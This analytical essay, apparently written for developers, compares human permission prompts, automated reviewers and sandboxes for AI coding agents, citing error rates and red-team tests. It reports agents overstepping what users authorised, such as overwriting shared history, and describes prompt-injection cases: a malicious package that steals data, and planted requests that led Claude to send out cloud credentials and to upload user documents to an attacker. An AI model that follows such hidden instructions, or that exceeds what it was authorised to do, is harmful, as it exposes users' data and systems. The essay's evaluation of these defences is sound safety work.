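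These experiments measured the same people repeatedly, so differences between people can't explain the decline. Habituation therefore probably contributed to the fall in catch rate during Anthropic's coding sessions. Given the overnight recovery, agent makers could check for this by comparing how often users refuse planted commands late in the evening and at the start of the next working day.

Changing a prompt's appearance can only make people look at it again. Someone who looks closely at `terraform destroy` still can't see which servers and databases it will delete. Changing the appearance would probably help most with commands whose danger is visible in the text, such as one that ends in `~/`.

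### How agent prompts differ

Agent prompts vary more than the older warnings. A browser has a handful of warnings, while an agent can propose a command its user has never seen. New content might hold users' attention for longer, but it usually appears in the same box with the same buttons. The variety also makes each decision harder, because experience with one command may not help with the next.

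The person answering an agent's prompt asked for the work that produced it. The agent's request looks like the next step in their own task, and refusing it may stop that task, whereas a malware warning signals that something unexpected has happened. Drug alerts are the closest match because they also interrupt professionals during work they have chosen to do. But a clinician knows why they chose the drug, while a developer has to work out why the agent chose the command.

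The older evidence applies best to the minority of agent actions that can't be undone. Nobody can withdraw a password once a stranger has it, just as a clinician can't take back a dose the patient has swallowed. Other agent actions are easy to reverse. A developer can undo an edit to a file under version control in seconds, so it may be sensible to approve the edit at a glance and check the result later.

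The most important difference may be what triggers the prompt. Browsers showed malware warnings only when they had specific evidence against a site, and most people heeded them. Vista prompted users whenever a program needed administrator rights, whether or not it was harmful, and they approved about nine times in ten. Most agents, like Vista, prompt for whole categories of action. The designs and risks also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people would take an agent's prompts more seriously if they appeared only when there was a specific reason for concern.

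## Automated reviewers compared with human approval

Most agents prompt for whole categories of action because a simple rule can't distinguish a dangerous command from a harmless one of the same type. Automated reviewers are meant to make that distinction for each action. Claude Code, Codex, Kiro and Copilot all offer an automated reviewer, and Anthropic has compared Claude Code's reviewer with people on the same commands.

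### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Many actions in auto mode never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, then allows file reads, searches and most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts those edits because the user can check them later through version control. Auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all `python` commands, because such a rule would let the commands that can do the most damage skip review.

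Nearly everything else goes to a separate model, which works in two steps. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

In the failing-test session, the test run would probably pass the fast filter, but the download is harder to predict. Willison published parts of the original policy. It let an agent install libraries the project already listed but not ones the agent had picked itself, partly because a malicious package can have a name very close to a real one. The reasoning pass would have to decide whether a request to fix a test also covers a new library.

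The reviewer has to judge what the user authorised as well as what the action would do. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, is too vague to authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

The reviewer can sometimes see more than a permission prompt shows. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks the script as well as the command that starts it. But the reviewer can't see a script that was already in the project, because it gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the output of the tools. Anthropic left out the output so that instructions hidden in a web page can't influence the reviewer. It also left out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own request. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach.

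According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer sees relevant tool output and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only checks. It can therefore find out more about what a command will affect, but what it reads can also contain hidden instructions.

### What the reasoning pass gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for both steps in March 2026.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning pass |
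|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning pass cleared about 95% of the safe actions that the filter had flagged, but also some of the overreach. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to prevent such mistakes, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

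The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. If the reviewer missed nine of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer has also changed since March and now runs on a newer model by default.

Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million actions, the fast filter alone would block 934 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about 84,900 safe ones. Adding the reasoning pass reduces those numbers to 830 and about 4,000, so it lets through 104 more dangerous actions but wrongly blocks about 80,900 fewer safe ones. That is worthwhile unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

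### Refusals that let the agent continue

The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. In a session with 250 reviewed actions, a false rejection rate of 0.4% gives a 63% chance of at least one false rejection. If every false rejection stopped the work, a developer who left an agent running overnight might find that it had done nothing since midnight.

Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false rejection then leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another path. Codex gives its agent similar instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

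The reasoning pass is harder to justify if wrongly blocked actions cost little to retry. If a retry costs ten cents in computing and delay, using the fast filter alone would be worthwhile for any dangerous action that would cost more than about $78. But the filter's many false rejections would soon bring the prompts back, because Claude Code returns to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. An agent doing only safe work would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed actions at the filter's 8.5% false rejection rate, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate with the reasoning pass.

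Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action past the reviewer. Suppose an agent keeps trying variations of the same dangerous action, and the reviewer has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, there is a 43% chance that one gets through before three blocks in a row trigger a prompt. The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that recognises the first attempt will tend to recognise the next. Codex similarly interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

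Some blocks stop safe actions. About 10% of Gusto's sessions include a block, which Anthropic describes as evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. False rejections alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions and the 0.4% false-rejection rate applied.

### The reviewers in Codex, Kiro and Copilot

Codex's reviewer checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 did, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative because the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

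The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct or the 713 approvals were safe. OpenAI tested the reviewer's accuracy separately on synthetic cases, because its traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overreach in that test. Real overreach may be harder to catch. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of the synthetic leaks, although the two tests also involved different kinds of harm.

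Giri and Raina report on a week of internal use of Kiro's reviewer at Amazon. Permission rules decided about 70% of actions, and the reviewer handled the rest. Of the actions it reviewed, about 97% needed no answer from the user, about 2% went to the user and under 1% were blocked. For every 10,000 actions, that means about 3,000 reviews and 60 prompts. Kiro had previously prompted users on about 1,580 of every 10,000 tool calls, though that figure may cover different users and work.

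Giri and Raina give no catch rate or false rejection rate. The 97% approval rate nearly matches the share of prompts that Kiro's users approved, but that doesn't show that either reviewer was right.

According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's reviewer lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends all others to the user, so it never has to decide that an action is dangerous. This should make overcautious mistakes less serious, but it leaves the hardest decisions to people.

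| Product | Is the reviewer on by default? | What happens if it doesn't approve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | The agent looks for another route, and repeated blocks bring back prompts |
| Codex | No, prompts go to the user | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user |
| Kiro | No | Kiro blocks the action if it seems unsafe and asks the user if the reviewer is unsure |
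| Copilot | No, the user selects it | Copilot asks the user |

According to Anthropic, a user's or administrator's choice overrides Claude Code's default. Organisations using its configuration for US health privacy rules still start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs. Nobody is present to answer prompts in scripted runs, and Claude Code refuses anything that would need approval. For Codex, OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer and an automated reviewer as an option.

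### Testing a reviewer against users' approvals

OpenAI measured how often its reviewer blocks requests that users would allow by running it on requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a reasonable estimate of how often it would overrule users, but not of how often it would be wrong to do so.

A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this test. A block counts as friction even if the user had overlooked a danger. If one in 100 of the user-approved requests was dangerous, a reviewer that blocked 90.3% of those and no safe ones would score 99.1%. It would get the same score if none of the requests was dangerous and it wrongly blocked 0.9% of them.

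The 52 cases in Anthropic's test of real overreach came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed could not have entered the test. The cases therefore lean towards dangers that people can recognise, and the reviewer might miss more than 17% of dangers that are harder to recognise.

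In a better test, graders would decide whether each action was safe without seeing the user's decision. To save effort, companies could grade every request on which the user and the automated reviewer disagreed, but only a random sample of the requests that both approved.

### The same 1,053 commands

Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the dangerous commands it had planted for 1,053 testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of the commands, while the testers refused 143.

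| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone would have stopped 937 dangerous commands (89.0%), 794 more than the testers alone. Using both would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943 (89.6%).

The testers refused six of the 116 planted commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%. They refused 13.6% of all the planted commands, so they would have refused about 16 of these if people and the reviewer made unrelated mistakes. The 5% rate is not much higher than the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code users refuse. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. This overlap makes human approval less useful as a second check on the reviewer.

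The people in the comparison were hurried and working in a test environment, so it can't show how the reviewer would compare with an engineer who stops to work out what each command does. In March, Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably be worse off with auto mode.

Anthropic didn't publish the reviewer's false rejection rate for this test. If the reviewer blocked 0.4% of safe commands, as it did in March, its approval would multiply the odds of danger by 0.11, compared with an estimated 0.89 for the testers' approval. Even if it blocked 10% of safe commands, the multiplier would rise only to 0.12, because the reviewer would still catch most dangerous commands. The extra false rejections would affect the agent's progress much more than the evidence an approval provides.

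### Serious harm in real sessions

The planted commands show what each reviewer would have stopped, but not how much harm occurs in ordinary work. To study that harm, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

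Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer. The published percentages would then mean that about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 auto mode sessions contained serious harm, making manual approval slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

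Users also chose their own mode. People who switched to auto mode in its first months may have been more experienced, or they may have kept using manual approval for work on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. Either difference would make manual sessions look worse. Comparing sessions with similar tasks would reduce this bias, and assigning the mode at random would reduce it further.

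Allow rules could also explain part of the gap. In a manual session, a saved rule can let many actions run without individual approval. Auto mode does not apply the broadest of those rules. If much of the serious harm came from commands that a `python` rule had allowed, auto mode may have been safer simply because it checked them, and a person might have stopped some of them if prompted.

The grader was also a model, so it might make the same mistakes as the reviewer. If both misread the same remark as the user's consent, the reviewer allows the action and the grader records it as something the user requested. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

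### Testing by vendors and by outsiders

Anthropic brought in outside testers, but it commissioned their work and announced the results along with the new default. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

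A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

Claude had most of its advantage in that test even without a reviewer. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's reviewer made a larger measurable difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

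In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on ambiguous requests and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several automated reviewers. On one benchmark, agents caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no reviewer. Five reviewers that judged from text reduced that only to between 14.8% and 18.8%. The study's own reviewer, CAPER, which also receives a report of the command's effects, reduced it to 6.7%. These results suggest that some dangerous commands may get past the other reviewers because their effects aren't clear from the text.

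A second benchmark pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that uses a corresponding command. CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. Without the report of what the command did, the same approach blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks.

CAPER's developers also had a product to promote, and benchmarks built around deceptive commands will make any text-based reviewer look weak. But the result fits the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where people also caught more malicious requests when the prompt explained the consequences.

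### The case for enforced boundaries

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But he objects that a model's judgement is never certain, and he pointed out in August 2026 that an 89% catch rate lets 11% of dangerous commands run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents in a sandbox, where the operating system enforces the same limits every time.

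One of Willison's examples is a malicious software package whose instructions for developers include downloading some files before running the tests. The download command looks like ordinary setup, but it runs a second package that steals data. An agent following the instructions would be doing what the user asked, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it. A sandbox without access to the attacker's server would stop the theft even if the agent and the reviewer were both fooled.

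Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious request into Claude Code. The request's ordinary setup steps hid an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request has little basis for blocking an action that the request itself calls for, but a limit on network access would have stopped the transfer.

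Badly placed boundaries also fail. In another case, Claude Cowork's network limits allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file got the agent to upload the user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because its rule checked only the destination service, not the account.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a replacement for a sandbox. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, and OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before changing the reviewer if the reviewer receives too many routine requests.

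### How sandboxing reduces prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code's sandbox avoids most prompts. Commands can change files only in the project folder, and they reach the internet through a separate program that requires the user's approval before connecting to a new website. The same limits apply to any program a command starts.

The 84% fall in prompts that Anthropic reported in 2025 came from use inside the company, according to a Japanese translation of the announcement, Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025). People there may have configured their sandboxes better than most users would. With the same reduction, a developer who answered 100 prompts a day would answer 16. At ten seconds each, that would take less than three minutes a day instead of about 17.

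The drop in prompts doesn't show which ones disappeared. If a developer refused three of the original 100 and all three concerned actions outside the sandbox, the approval rate would fall from 97% to 81%, but it would stay at 97% if the refusals were spread evenly. Anthropic hasn't published approval rates with and without the sandbox, which would give some idea of whether the remaining prompts are more useful.

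### Reviewing production changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its test results only if those users review more carefully than the testers did. An inattentive person adds almost nothing to the automated review, but someone who knows the system may recognise a server name that a model would not.

People usually follow this advice by writing an ask rule, such as one that forces a prompt before any Terraform command. But Claude Code and Kiro both apply ask rules before sending anything to the reviewer, so the user's answer replaces the reviewer's decision. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and the reviewer catches 89%, an ask rule would make an inattentive user less safe. A product could avoid this by sending the action to the reviewer first and asking the user only if the reviewer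 approves.

The loss of Grigorev's database shows what automated review and human approval might each add. Auto mode now blocks `terraform destroy` by default, and it treats a limit stated in the conversation, such as his instruction not to touch production, as a reason to block. But a user's approval in the chat can lift some blocks, and Grigorev had agreed to the command. The reviewer could not have learned from the tool output that the state file now listed the live site, but Grigorev could have seen this in Terraform's list of what it would delete.

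### Whether people read the prompts that remain

Agent makers hope that people who see fewer prompts will read each one more carefully. Anthropic reports that users of its own products pay less attention to each approval as the number of approvals grows. Its testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. But they missed 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough if it only kept people as attentive as they were at the start.

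The simulated day of errands is the closest thing to a direct test. Having a model answer eight of the 18 prompts didn't help people block more of the overreach, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Windows Vista users approved a slightly larger share of prompts after Microsoft made them rarer. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also looked less closely at what they approved, though trust in the agent could explain both. The paper concludes that developers may scrutinize approval requests least when they delegate most.

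*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulation of 125 actions. The simulated reviewer is reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily worse, so sending it fewer actions can prevent mistakes. The model assumes this decline, and the paper states that it didn't test people.

Rarer prompts could still be more useful even if people read them no more carefully. Suppose one in 1,000 actions that reach Kiro's reviewer is dangerous, and the 2% it refers to the user as uncertain include half of the dangerous ones. One prompt in 40 would then be for a dangerous action. If an inattentive person catches 13.6% of these, spending ten seconds on each prompt would be worthwhile if a dangerous action cost more than about $49, compared with about $1,200 when one prompt in 1,000 was for a dangerous action.

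When people get fewer prompts, they also have time for better ones that explain consequences. These would add 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts, but less than five minutes for someone who answers 16.

After repeated blocks, Kiro goes back to asking the user and includes the reviewer's reason in the prompt. These prompts appear for a specific reason, like the browser warnings that most people heeded. Amazon could test whether showing the reason helps by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among these prompts and showing the reason to half the users. It would also need to count refusals of safe commands, because people who see the reason may refuse more often whether or not a command is dangerous.
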